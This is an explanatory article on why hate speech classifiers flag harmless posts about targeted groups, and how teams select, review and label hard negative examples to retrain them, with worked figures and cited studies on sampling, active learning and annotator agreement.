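# Human-reviewed negative examples for hate speech classifiers: how they are collected and what they improve

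## Why hate speech classifiers flag harmless posts about targeted groups

Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, such as Muslims, women or disabled people, or at individuals because they belong to one. A hate speech classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be hate speech. Social media companies use classifiers to remove posts or send them to human moderators, and researchers use them to estimate how much hate speech a platform carries. These classifiers often flag harmless posts that merely mention the groups they are supposed to protect. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that judged the sentence "She makes me happy to be gay" abusive.

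One remedy is to have people review the posts a classifier flags, write more harmless examples by hand, and retrain the classifier on both. Whether this can work depends on why the classifier flags harmless posts, and much of the cause is its training data.

### From a score to a flag

A hate speech classifier is trained on a collection of texts that people have labelled as hate speech or not. The model scores each text between 0 and 1, and a training program adjusts the model's weights so that hateful texts score higher and harmless ones lower. After many passes, the weights reflect whatever best separates the two labels in that collection. The procedure does not distinguish features that make a text hateful from those that happen to accompany hate.

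The operator sets a threshold, and any text that scores above it is flagged. A lower threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) used a threshold of 50% when testing Perspective, Google's comment-scoring service.

The table shows invented results for 10,000 posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
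| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The 198 harmless posts that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 20 hateful posts that it missed are false negatives. Several measures follow from these counts:

- Prevalence, the share of all posts that are hate speech, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
- Recall, the share of all hate speech that the classifier flags, is 80 in 100, or 80%.
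- The false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it flags, is 198 in 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hate speech, is 80 in 278, or 29%.

This classifier is right about 98% of all posts, yet seven in ten of its flags are wrong. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). F1 is 0.42 for the hateful class and 0.99 for the harmless class, calculated with the two labels reversed. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, here 0.71, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. Averages weighted by class size can hide poor performance on a rare class. The best model in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) had an overall precision of 0.91 but a precision of 0.44 for hate speech.

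The threshold that gives a classifier its highest F1 on a dataset can still make it flag many harmless posts about one group. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) chose each classifier's threshold this way. Among texts about gay people, Perspective then flagged 87 hateful ones and 508 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. One text the classifiers wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome". The researchers did not find this problem in the results of the study they were replicating, so they attribute it to their own thresholds.

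Precision also depends on the stream of posts. Take N posts, and write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Of the pN hateful posts the classifier flags prN, and of the (1 − p)N harmless posts it flags (1 − p)fN. Precision is the number of hateful posts flagged divided by the number of all posts flagged, and N cancels:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

With recall held at 80% and the false positive rate at 2%, precision falls as hateful posts become rarer. It is 98% when half of all posts are hateful, roughly the mix in some research datasets, 82% when 10% are, and 29% when 1% are, as in the table. Hateful posts can be even rarer on real platforms. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found an average prevalence of 0.7% on Twitter, at which precision would be 22%.

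The formula also shows that, at 1% prevalence, reducing false positives can improve precision much more than raising recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 29% to 34%, while cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 80% if recall stayed the same.

### How an identity term becomes evidence of hate

"She makes me happy to be gay" contains no insult, but it includes an identity term, a word that names a social group. In many training sets, that word alone predicts the hate speech label.

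Classifiers make this mistake partly because of how researchers collect texts. Hate speech is rare, so a team that labelled random posts would spend nearly all its effort on harmless ones. Most teams search for likely abuse instead. Davidson and colleagues searched for tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of words that internet users had identified as hate speech, and paid crowd workers to label about 25,000 of them. Even among these tweets, a majority of labellers saw hate speech in only 5%. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six frequently cited datasets and found that none was a purely random sample.

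Suppose 10,000 posts on a platform contain the word "gay" and 300 of them are hateful. A researcher builds a training set by searching for posts that contain an insult from a prepared list. Because these insults are much more common in hateful posts, the search finds 200 of the 300 hateful posts but only 100 of the 9,700 harmless ones. It also finds 2,700 posts without the word "gay", of which 270 are hateful. In the training set, 67% of the posts with the word are hateful, compared with 3% on the platform and 10% of the training posts without the word.

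If a model can detect only whether a post contains the word "gay", its training error is lowest when it scores posts with the word at 0.67 and all others at 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, it will flag all 10,000 posts on the platform that contain the word, and 9,700 of those flags will be wrong.

Real classifiers also use the other words in a post, but these don't always offset the effect of a word like "gay". In a simple model, each word multiplies the odds that a post is hateful by some factor. The word "gay" moves the odds from 1:9 to 2:1, a factor of 18, so the other words must more than halve the odds to avoid a flag. A long post about a film may contain enough words that are more common in harmless posts to do that. The other words in "I am a gay man" don't lower the odds enough, because they are about as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones.

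Classifiers built on BERT can treat a group's name as a sign of hate, even though BERT, a language model from Google, represents each word in its context and could in principle help them avoid this mistake. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, estimated how much each word moved the scores of a BERT classifier. "Muslim", "jews", "mosques" and "homosexuality" were among the twenty most influential words, along with outright slurs. The training posts were a random sample from Gab, a social network with a great deal of hate speech, so collecting posts by keyword search cannot be the whole explanation. Group names can appear disproportionately in hateful posts on the platform itself. Zhang and colleagues counted words in a set of Wikipedia comments to which Dixon and colleagues had earlier tried adding harmless examples. Of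 the 868 comments containing "gay", 57.4% were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all 159,686 comments.

The skew differs from word to word. In the same comments, the rate for "black" was only slightly above average, at 13.1%. Errors are also uneven. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), the models flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexuals but only 3% of those that mentioned Buddhists.

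Classifiers can also learn to treat words other than identity terms as signs of abuse. One popular Twitter dataset contained many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on it and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though the researchers judged at most 5% to be abusive. Ordinary testing does not reveal this problem because the test texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts, so the same words predict the same labels. This classifier's macro F1 was 80.5 out of 100 on its own dataset but below 62 on each of five others.

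### Which harmless posts get flagged

Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck, a collection of functional tests. Each test uses a set of short texts to check one ability of a classifier. The table gives the share of harmless texts that two classifiers wrongly flagged. One is a BERT model that the team trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset, and the other is Perspective as of December 2020.

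| Harmless text | Example | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]." | 79% | 16% |
| Praise of a group | "[Group] are great." | 78% | 46% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 73% | 84% |
| Reclaimed slur | a slur that a speaker applies proudly to themselves | 60% | 72% |
| Abuse of an individual, not as a group member | "You make me sick." | 72% | 15% |
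| Abuse of an unprotected group | "Artists are parasites to our society." | 65% | 37% |

Flagged neutral mentions of a group show most clearly that a classifier is reacting to a word rather than its meaning. This can happen even when the word doesn't refer to people. *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2020) reports that reviewers checked 1,000 chess comments flagged by at least one of two classifiers and found that 82.4% were false positives. The likely triggers were words such as "black", "white" and "attack".

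News reports combine identity terms with violent or distressing subjects. Kennedy and colleagues ran their BERT classifier on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained identity terms but, outside quotations, no hate speech. It flagged about 22% of them. One flagged text said that, for many Africans, the most threatening kind of hatred is black against black.

Counter-speech poses a harder problem, because the post does contain a hateful phrase and only the context makes it harmless. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies that distinction to moderation. Negation causes the same difficulty. Perspective flagged 96% of HateCheck's negated statements, which include sentences saying that no member of a group deserves to die.

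People disagree about how to judge reclaimed slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing slurs against their own group. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So for many of these posts, the text alone may not be enough to tell whether a flag is an error.

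Abuse aimed at no protected group is harmless only in the sense that it falls outside the definition of hate speech, and it may well break a platform's other rules. It is also a large source of false positives in practice. In Tonneau and colleagues' random samples of tweets, offensive but not hateful posts made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets on average.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck and found that neutral mentions were no longer the main difficulty. Each model exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and on harmless texts. However, one model still flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate to condemn it, reclaimed slurs still caused false alarms, and 24 of the 26 texts that all four models got wrong were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets. HateCheck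 consists of short English test sentences, so real posts may well be harder. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services still frequently relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech.

### Who bears the cost

Wrong removals most affect the people moderation should protect. Members of a group mention it more often than others do, reclaim slurs against it and respond to attacks on it. Röttger and colleagues point out that misclassifying reclaimed slurs penalises the communities that hate speech targets, and that misclassifying counter-speech undermines efforts to fight hate. Dialect can make the problem worse. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that classifiers disproportionately put tweets by African Americans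 into hateful or abusive classes. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongful removal of posts about disability led disabled users to censor themselves and withdraw.

A higher threshold would spare some of these posts but could let through more hate against the same groups. Hartmann and colleagues audited five services and found that they over-flagged content related to LGBTQIA+ people and also missed much of the implicit hate against them, which avoids slurs and explicit wording. To reduce both errors, the classifier has to get better at ranking hateful posts above harmless ones, which requires changing its training data.

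### The loop in outline

In the toy example, the word "gay" appeared in 200 hateful and 100 harmless training texts. With 900 more harmless texts that contain it, the ratio becomes 200 to 1,000, and the word-only model scores posts containing the word at 0.17, well below the threshold. But the word then no longer helps the classifier flag the 200 hateful posts, so recall will fall unless the classifier finds better evidence in the rest of the text.

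The loop applies this correction repeatedly. The current classifier flags posts, and people review them. The team adds the posts that reviewers judge to be wrongly flagged to the training data as negative examples, meaning examples labeled "not hate speech", along with harmless texts that people have written for this purpose. It then retrains the classifier and measures precision, recall and the false positive rate on texts not used in training. Each pass is called a round, and the next round starts with the new classifier, which will make different mistakes. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used a similar loop in *Learning from the Worst*, in which annotators wrote both hateful and harmless texts to trick the current model.

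A model-flagged negative is an existing text that the classifier flagged as hate speech and a reviewer judged harmless. It is a hard negative because the current classifier gets it wrong. Model-flagged negatives from live traffic also have the spelling, slang and subject matter of real posts. But they include few examples about groups that users rarely mention, even if the classifier often wrongly flags harmless posts about those groups.

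A curated negative is a harmless text that people wrote or selected to fill a known gap. A team can produce fifty for a rarely mentioned group in an afternoon. It can also create a contrast pair by making the smallest edit that turns a hateful text into a harmless one. However, curated negatives may not resemble anything users post, and the team must run them through the current classifier to find out whether it mislabels them.

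## Choosing which posts people should review

The loop begins with choosing which posts to review, because no team can read everything its classifier scores. The invented classifier from earlier catches 80% of hate speech and wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts, on a stream where 1% of posts are hateful. A thousand posts drawn at random from that stream will contain about 20 hard negatives and 10 hateful posts. Nearly all the rest are harmless posts that the classifier already does not flag. A thousand flagged posts will contain about 710 hard negatives.

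Hard negatives also change the classifier more during training. Under log loss, the usual training objective, the correction from each post is proportional to the gap between its score and its label, which is 0 for a harmless post. A harmless post that scores 0.55 therefore produces a correction more than 25 times as large as that from a harmless post that scores 0.02.

### Selecting by score

Reviewers can start with the highest-scored posts and work down. They will find the non-hateful posts that the classifier scores highest, and these errors matter most on a platform that removes high-scoring posts automatically. But hate speech is most concentrated at the top, so fewer of the reviewed posts are negatives. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, ran ten classifiers on 100 million Nigerian tweets and had people label 200 high-scoring tweets from each classifier.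 Half were hateful, 22% were offensive but not hateful, and 28% were neutral.

High-scoring posts can also be repetitive. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) found that top-ranked tweets covered a narrower range of hate than exists online. High-scoring false positives are probably repetitive too, since near-identical posts get near-identical scores.

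A second option is to review posts near the threshold, where the classifier is least sure. When hate speech is rare, most posts just above the threshold are hard negatives. Harmless posts just below it are already classified correctly. So a little under half of these reviews produce a hard negative, and none finds a post the classifier got confidently wrong.

Sampling within score bands avoids both extremes. A team ranks posts by score, divides the ranking into bands and draws some posts at random from each. Tonneau and colleagues used five bands: the top 1,000 tweets, then tweets down to rank 10,000, 100,000, one million and ten million. In the last rounds they drew 20 tweets from each band, so a tweet had a 1 in 50 chance of review in the top band and a 1 in 450,000 chance in the bottom one. One stated purpose was to find false positives. After 25 rounds they had 2,405 usable labels, about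 a quarter of them hateful and the rest negatives. Some of the negatives were easy ones, because the lower bands include tweets with low scores.

Tonneau and colleagues also built a training sample by searching for 89 hate words and the names of 12 communities. For each community, they added 50 random tweets that mentioned it, to keep the classifier from associating the name with hate. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in this sample lacked a search keyword, compared with 72.5% in the score-band sample. They then cut both samples to the same size and mix of labels and trained classifiers on each. The score-band sample gave higher average precision (precision averaged over levels of recall) on a random sample of tweets. Both samples had the same number of negatives, so the gain came from more varied examples. Still, the best classifier's average precision was only 34% on random tweets, compared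 with 83% to 90% on test sets rich in hate.

A platform that already sends flagged posts to moderators gets many negatives without extra labelling. On Nigerian Twitter, where only 0.16% of tweets were hateful, reviewing the top-scoring 1%, about 9,200 tweets a day, would catch 60% of the hateful ones. About 880 of the reviewed tweets would be hateful, and the other 8,300 or so would be negatives.

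### Clean sources, appeals and random samples

A team can run its classifier on text that almost never contains hate speech, such as newspaper articles, and review only what it flags. Nearly every flag is then an error, as it was when Kennedy and colleagues ran their classifier on *New York Times* articles, so reviewers mainly need to remove passages that quote hate speech. This method finds high-confidence errors, including errors about groups that a platform's users seldom mention. It cannot find wrongly flagged slang, reclaimed slurs or arguments between users, and a classifier trained on many of these articles may learn only that newspaper prose is harmless.

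User appeals supply removed posts from real traffic whose posters object to the removal. They can reveal an error at any score above the threshold, even 0.99. Appeals do not reveal missed hate speech or wrongful removals that the user accepts, and users who withdraw from a platform after a wrongful removal are unlikely to appeal. People who post hate speech can also appeal. The share of appeals that yield a hard negative therefore depends on who appeals, and a team has to measure it on its own platform.

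A random sample of all posts contains each kind of error in its true proportion, but very few errors overall. Tonneau and colleagues labelled 30,000 random tweets and found 49 hateful ones. Random sampling is a poor way to collect hard negatives, but it gives an unbiased estimate of the false positive rate and is the only one of these methods that can find hate speech the classifier scored near zero.

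### Pooling

Search engine researchers have long faced a similar problem: very few documents in a large collection are relevant to a given query, and people cannot read them all. Rahman and colleagues borrowed two of their methods, pooling and active learning. Pooling uses several classifiers to decide which posts are worth reading:

1. Collect several existing hate speech datasets and several types of classifier, and train each type on each dataset.
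2. Score every post in a large random collection with each trained classifier.
3. Put a post in the pool if at least one classifier scores it above a chosen threshold.
4. Draw as many posts at random from the pool as people can label.

Lowering the threshold in the third step makes the pool more varied, but a smaller share of it is hateful. Rahman and colleagues trained five types of classifier on each of five datasets, which gave them 25 models. A tweet could enter the pool if only one model scored it above the threshold, so hateful tweets missed by the models trained on one dataset could still be included. Tweets that all 25 models scored low were left out.

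Crowd workers labelled 4,999 tweets from the pool. They judged 14.1% hateful, and the other 85.9% became negative examples. Many of these were the kind that classifiers get wrong. In the test portion of the dataset, 518 of the 812 harmless tweets contained a word from standard lists of hate words. A BERT classifier wrongly flagged 17% of those 518 as hateful, compared with 4% of the harmless tweets without such a word.

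The pool also contained hate that a keyword search would miss. For every 100 hateful tweets with a listed hate word, it had 14.6 without one. The best earlier dataset in the comparison, which combined keyword search with random sampling, had 10.4.

### Active learning

Pooling needs existing datasets, which many languages lack. Active learning needs only a few labelled posts to start. The team trains a classifier on them, scores the unlabelled posts, and uses a selection rule to pick a batch for review. The team then adds the reviewers' labels to the training data, retrains the classifier, and repeats the process until the budget runs out. Uncertainty sampling picks the posts with scores closest to 0.5, while certainty sampling picks the posts with the highest scores.

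Rahman and colleagues compared these rules on their pooled tweets by hiding the labels and revealing each one only when the classifier selected that tweet. They started with five hateful and five harmless tweets. Certainty sampling did better than uncertainty sampling, especially when the budget covered a fifth of the tweets or less. Active learning had found about 80% of the hateful tweets once half the tweets were labelled. About 23% of the labelled tweets were hateful at that point, so even a rule designed to find hate produced about three negatives for each hateful tweet.

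Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (*Is More Data Better?*, 2022) ran a similar simulation to see how few labels a classifier needs. They built pools of 20,000 texts from Wikipedia comments and from tweets, with abuse making up 50%, 10% or 5% of each pool. They first trained the classifier on 20 texts found by keyword, then added 50 labeled texts per round, chosen by uncertainty sampling. A small pretrained language model needed between 170 and 300 labels to reach 90% of the macro F1 it reached with all 20,000. On Wikipedia comments with 5% abuse, its macro F1 was 0.855 with at most 2,000 labels and 0.807 with all 20,000.

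Uncertainty sampling helped more when abuse was rarer, because it picked out abusive texts and so made the labelled set more balanced. On the Wikipedia pools with 5% and 10% abuse, it needed 100 to 150 fewer labels than random sampling. Kirk and colleagues caution that both datasets contain mostly explicit abuse, which may be easier to learn, and that people may take longer to label uncertain texts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) found no reliable gain over random sampling in a pool of German TikTok comments that a language model had already filtered by topic.

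### Why confident errors escape

In the simple odds model, the word "gay" multiplied the odds that a post is hateful by 18, which gave a post with that word a score of 0.67. If "Muslim" has the same factor, a harmless post with both words has odds of 36 to 1, or a score of 0.97. A team that reviews only posts scored between 0.4 and 0.6 won't see either post. Because the team doesn't label them, they may well score just as high after retraining and go unreviewed again.

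A classifier can make such errors with high confidence. One that Tonneau and colleagues had trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to tweets with a greeting in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria. The greeting contains a word spelled like an American antisemitic slur. Uncertainty sampling would skip these tweets because their scores are so high, but a reviewer who starts with the highest-scoring posts would see them early.

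Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured the corresponding problem for missed hate speech. Their classifier had to detect hate against any religious group in a set of social media comments, 1.34% of which contained it. It started with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful ones that all targeted Muslims. After active learning that picked the comments with the least certain predictions, the classifier identified only 2% of the test comments that attacked other religions, a smaller share than with random sampling.

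Discriminative active learning raised that figure to 55%. It trains a second model to distinguish labelled comments from unlabelled ones and sends reviewers the comments that look least like anything already labelled. It does not use the hate score, so the first classifier's confidence cannot keep a comment out of review. The test set contained only 63 hateful comments about the other religions, but Silcock and Löwe repeated each experiment 25 times and the gap is very large.

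These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, who worked with more common abuse and reported macro F1 for the whole test set. A classifier can score well on that measure while missing nearly all hate against a small group. False positives also remained common in Silcock and Löwe's test, where precision stayed below 20% with every selection method. Uncertainty sampling skips any post whose score is far from 0.5, so it misses confident false negatives and is likely to miss confident false positives too.

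Some evidence suggests that uncertainty sampling can correct false associations indirectly. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles, which cannot tell whether colour or shape matters until it sees a label for something like a blue square. They found that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels with uncertainty sampling, because the models selected examples that distinguish between two such explanations. A friendly film review that contains the word "gay" could serve the same purpose. The word raises the review's score and the rest of the text lowers it, so the score ends up near the middle, where uncertainty sampling is likely to select it. Labelling the review harmless weakens the word's effect everywhere, including in posts that reviewers never see. This works only if the pool contains enough of these mixed posts.

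The problem can also arise from how a company divides work between people and software. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes an advertising system in which AI removes some ads and sends those that need more nuanced judgement to people, whose decisions help build training data. In such a system, an ad that the AI wrongly removes with high confidence gets a corrected label only if it reaches a reviewer another way, such as through an audit or an appeal.

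### How OpenAI combined the methods

OpenAI's moderation classifier detects hateful content along with sexual content, violence, self-harm and harassment. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company selected training texts from its own traffic. The team drew a large random sample, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest model. It then selected texts in three parallel streams, the first taking texts at random, the second taking random texts that scored above a threshold in some category, and the third taking texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. The second stream can include confident errors that the third skips.

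The team then merged the streams and adjusted the mix using metadata about the texts, weighting each group of texts by the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 texts, for example, would get 10 times the weight of a group of 100, not 100 times. This kept common kinds of text from crowding out rare ones.

To test this selection, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds, choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000 in each round. They ran the same test with random selection. The table gives the results for the hateful category and for texts that broke no rule.

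| Label | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Safe in every category | 96.57% | 59.54% |

Active learning found 18 times as much hateful content as random selection and improved the classifier more in every category. Most of the selected texts were still negatives, but not all of these were hard negatives, because some already had low scores.

The team also looked for errors in the training data, rather than waiting for them to appear in traffic. It used input reduction, which deletes pieces of a training text one at a time for as long as the score stays above 0.8, leaving a fragment that scores high on its own. On average, this reduced texts from 722 characters to 16. The team estimated that about 97% of the fragments really were unsafe, and people reviewed the rest.

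For example, the model wrongly scored the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. It appeared in 21 training texts, 17 of them labelled undesired, and these came from the HateCheck functional tests. Input reduction gives a team a list of phrases that need more harmless examples. It finds only phrases that occur in the training data, so the Hausa greeting would not have appeared on a list made from American posts. OpenAI staff also tested new models by hand before release and found that the word "black" could raise the hate score of a sentence about cats.

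### Small samples for expert reviewers

If careful selection makes each label more useful, a few expert labels may be able to replace many cheap ones. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, tested this at Google on unsafe ads such as clickbait. A language model first labelled a large set of ads, and the team clustered the ads with each label by similarity of text. Where a clickbait cluster overlapped a benign one, the team sent experts pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels. If there were too many pairs, it prioritized those that covered more of the range of ads.

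This method looks for similar texts that the model has labelled differently, rather than texts with middling scores, so it could catch a confident error if the model had labelled a similar text correctly. If the model gives the same wrong label to every harmless post about a group, there may be no similar text with the opposite label, and so no pair to review.

Krause and Chang compared models trained on 250 to 450 expert-labelled ads with models trained on about 100,000 crowd-labelled ones. They measured the models' agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, kappa was higher with the expert-labelled ads, rising from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, kappa hardly changed on either task. About 60% of the expert-labelled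 ads were benign, compared with about 95% of the crowd-labelled ads.

The comparison changed both the choice of ads and the people who labelled them, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from selection. Krause and Chang report that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when agreement among the experts exceeds a kappa of about 0.8. That condition is hard to meet for hate speech. In the study by Chance and colleagues, the community members who judged slurs agreed at no more than 0.21.

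### Dividing 1,000 reviews

A worked example shows what a mixed selection might yield. Of every 10,000 posts, the invented classifier flags 278, and 198 of those flags are wrong. Suppose that its threshold is 0.5 and that the flagged posts divide as follows:

- 70 score above 0.9, and 35 of them are harmless.
- 90 score between 0.7 and 0.9, and 63 of them are harmless.
- 118 score between 0.5 and 0.7, and 100 of them are harmless.

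For the other methods, we make three more assumptions. Half of the posts close to the threshold are above it and half are below, and 10% of these posts are hateful. The classifier is wrong about 95% of the newspaper passages it flags, which are harmless. Users are right in 40% of appeals, but this is a guess that a real team would replace with its own figure. We also assume that the stream is large enough to fill every quota.

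| Posts reviewed | Reviews | Hard negatives | Hateful posts | Harmless posts not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Scores from 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 105 | 45 | 0 |
| Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 | 150 | 127 | 23 | 0 |
| Close to the threshold | 200 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Flagged newspaper passages | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Appeals | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Random posts | 200 | 4 | 2 | 194 |
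| Total | 1,000 | 511 | 205 | 284 |

Using the whole review budget on posts that score from 0.5 to 0.7 would yield more hard negatives, about 850. But that band holds only 100 of the 198 false positives in every 10,000 posts, and none of the 35 that score above 0.9. Those 35 are the posts a platform is most likely to remove without review, and each one produces a larger correction in training than a lower-scoring false positive does.

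A team that drops the 200 random reviews to save money loses only four hard negatives, but it also loses its only way to notice hate speech that the classifier scores near zero and its only unbiased check on the classifier's false positive rate. Even with 200 reviews, that check is rough, because chance alone could easily produce one or eight errors when four are expected.

None of these quotas guarantees examples about a particular group. If 1 in 200 hard negatives mentions disabled people, the whole budget yields two or three such posts. A team can raise that number by sampling by score from only the posts that contain the group's name, as Tonneau and colleagues did in their first ten rounds. When few users mention the group, people have to write the examples.

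## Labelling the reviewed posts

A post that the classifier flags becomes a negative example only when a reviewer rejects the flag. If the reviewer is wrong, a hateful post enters the training data as "not hate speech", and retraining lowers the scores of similar posts. One reviewer's quick reading is therefore a weak basis for a label.

### The review procedure

A team first writes down what it counts as hate speech, including how to label borderline cases such as quoted abuse or harsh criticism of a policy. Different definitions produce different negatives. *Explain the Flag* (2026) relabelled tweets from existing English, French and Greek datasets under its own definition, and the new labels often contradicted the original ones. So a team that borrows negatives from another dataset has to check them against its own definition.

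Reviewers then practise applying the definition. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), two people labelled tweets without written criteria, and two others labelled tweets after five hours of training. The untrained pair rated their confidence at 2 and 3 out of 5, and the trained pair rated theirs at 4.5 and 4. One of the untrained reviewers found many tweets in African American English hard to understand. Four people are too few to show how much training helps, and one of the trained reviewers had already studied the dialect.

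A second person reads each post without seeing the first reviewer's label. Teams settle disagreements in different ways. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, had several native speakers label each tweet and used the majority label, while a lead annotator for each language checked quality. *MexHat* (2026), a set of Mexican Spanish videos, let a hate speech label override a milder one, partly to have enough examples of each class. This keeps doubtful posts out of the negatives but adds them to the hateful examples. If those posts contain reclaimed slurs, the classifier will learn to flag more posts like them.

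The rule for handling disagreement between annotators can affect a large share of the data. For *BiaSWE* (2025), two to four experts labelled each of 450 Swedish posts. They unanimously called 172 posts hateful, and at least one expert called 288 hateful. A team would therefore get 162 negatives if it accepted only posts that no expert called hateful, and 278 if one "harmless" vote were enough. For hard negatives, a sensible compromise is to send disputed posts to an expert and leave out any that the expert also finds unclear.

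Disputed posts also show where the guidelines have gaps. The annotators in *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) disagreed substantially about types of hate speech in a pilot of 500 posts, then discussed the contested cases and wrote decision rules for them. For *AraHopeCorpus* (2026), which covers expressions of hope in Arabic comments, the team revised its guidance on religious expressions and sarcasm after a pilot and met weekly to keep annotators consistent. When a team changes a rule between rounds, it has to recheck the older negatives that the rule affects, or the training data will contain the same kind of post under both labels.

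*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, lists 13 whose creators dealt with disagreement by training annotators and 12 whose creators gave annotators tests, either before the work began or hidden within it. For 12 datasets, annotators met to settle disputed posts, and for 10 they met to refine the guidelines.

### Reading agreement statistics

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of posts that two reviewers label the same way. It is misleading when one label is rare. If two reviewers each call a random 5% of posts hateful, they will still agree on about 90% of posts.

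Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce if each reviewer used each label as often as they really did, but on random posts:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), two annotators agreed on 93% of items when looking for one form of hostility, but kappa was 0.50. Chance agreement must therefore have been about 86%, the level expected if each annotator found this form in seven or eight items out of 100. For another form, raw agreement was lower, at 89%, but kappa was higher, at 0.75, because chance agreement was only about 57%.

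Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works when some reviewers skipped some posts, and it can give small differences on a rating scale less weight than large ones. On all three measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Agreement scores around 0.5 are common for hate speech. Annotators in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 when they sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. In *Explain the Flag*, alpha was 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French. Agreement also depends on the mix of posts, so a team that reviews only flagged posts, many of them borderline, should expect lower agreement than on clearly harmless or clearly hateful posts.

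Labels can be wrong even when two reviewers agree on them. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety into categories and agreed on 511. Two of the researchers then checked those 511 labels against the guidelines and changed 120, or 23%. The task had many categories, so a yes-or-no question about hate speech would probably produce fewer such errors. Still, it makes sense for an expert to check a sample of the negatives that both reviewers agreed on.

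### What a few wrong negatives do

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 posts flagged by the example classifier, about 290 hateful and 710 harmless. The reviewer mistakes 10% of the hateful posts for harmless ones and 5% of the harmless posts for hateful ones. The resulting negatives are 675 harmless posts and 29 hateful ones, so 4% are mislabelled. The other 35 harmless posts enter the training data labelled as hate speech and reinforce the errors that the loop is meant to remove.

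The share of wrong negatives depends on where the posts come from. With the same reviewer, it is nearly 10% among posts that score above 0.9, half of which are hateful, and about 0.1% among random posts. Wrong negatives with high scores also do more damage. A hateful post that scores 0.95 but is labelled harmless produces a correction 1.7 times as large as the one from a true hard negative that scores 0.55.

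Reviewers are likely to miss the same kinds of hateful posts repeatedly. If the 29 hateful posts were spread evenly over every kind of hate, correctly labelled examples would far outnumber them. But suppose all 29 contain a coded phrase that the reviewer does not recognise, and the training data already has 40 posts with that phrase, all labelled hateful. A model that uses only the phrase would score these posts at 40/69, or 0.58. After another round with 29 more wrong negatives, the score would fall to 40/98, or 0.41, which is below the threshold. The classifier would then miss every post with the phrase and stop sending such posts to reviewers, who could find the mistake only in a random sample or a recheck of old labels.

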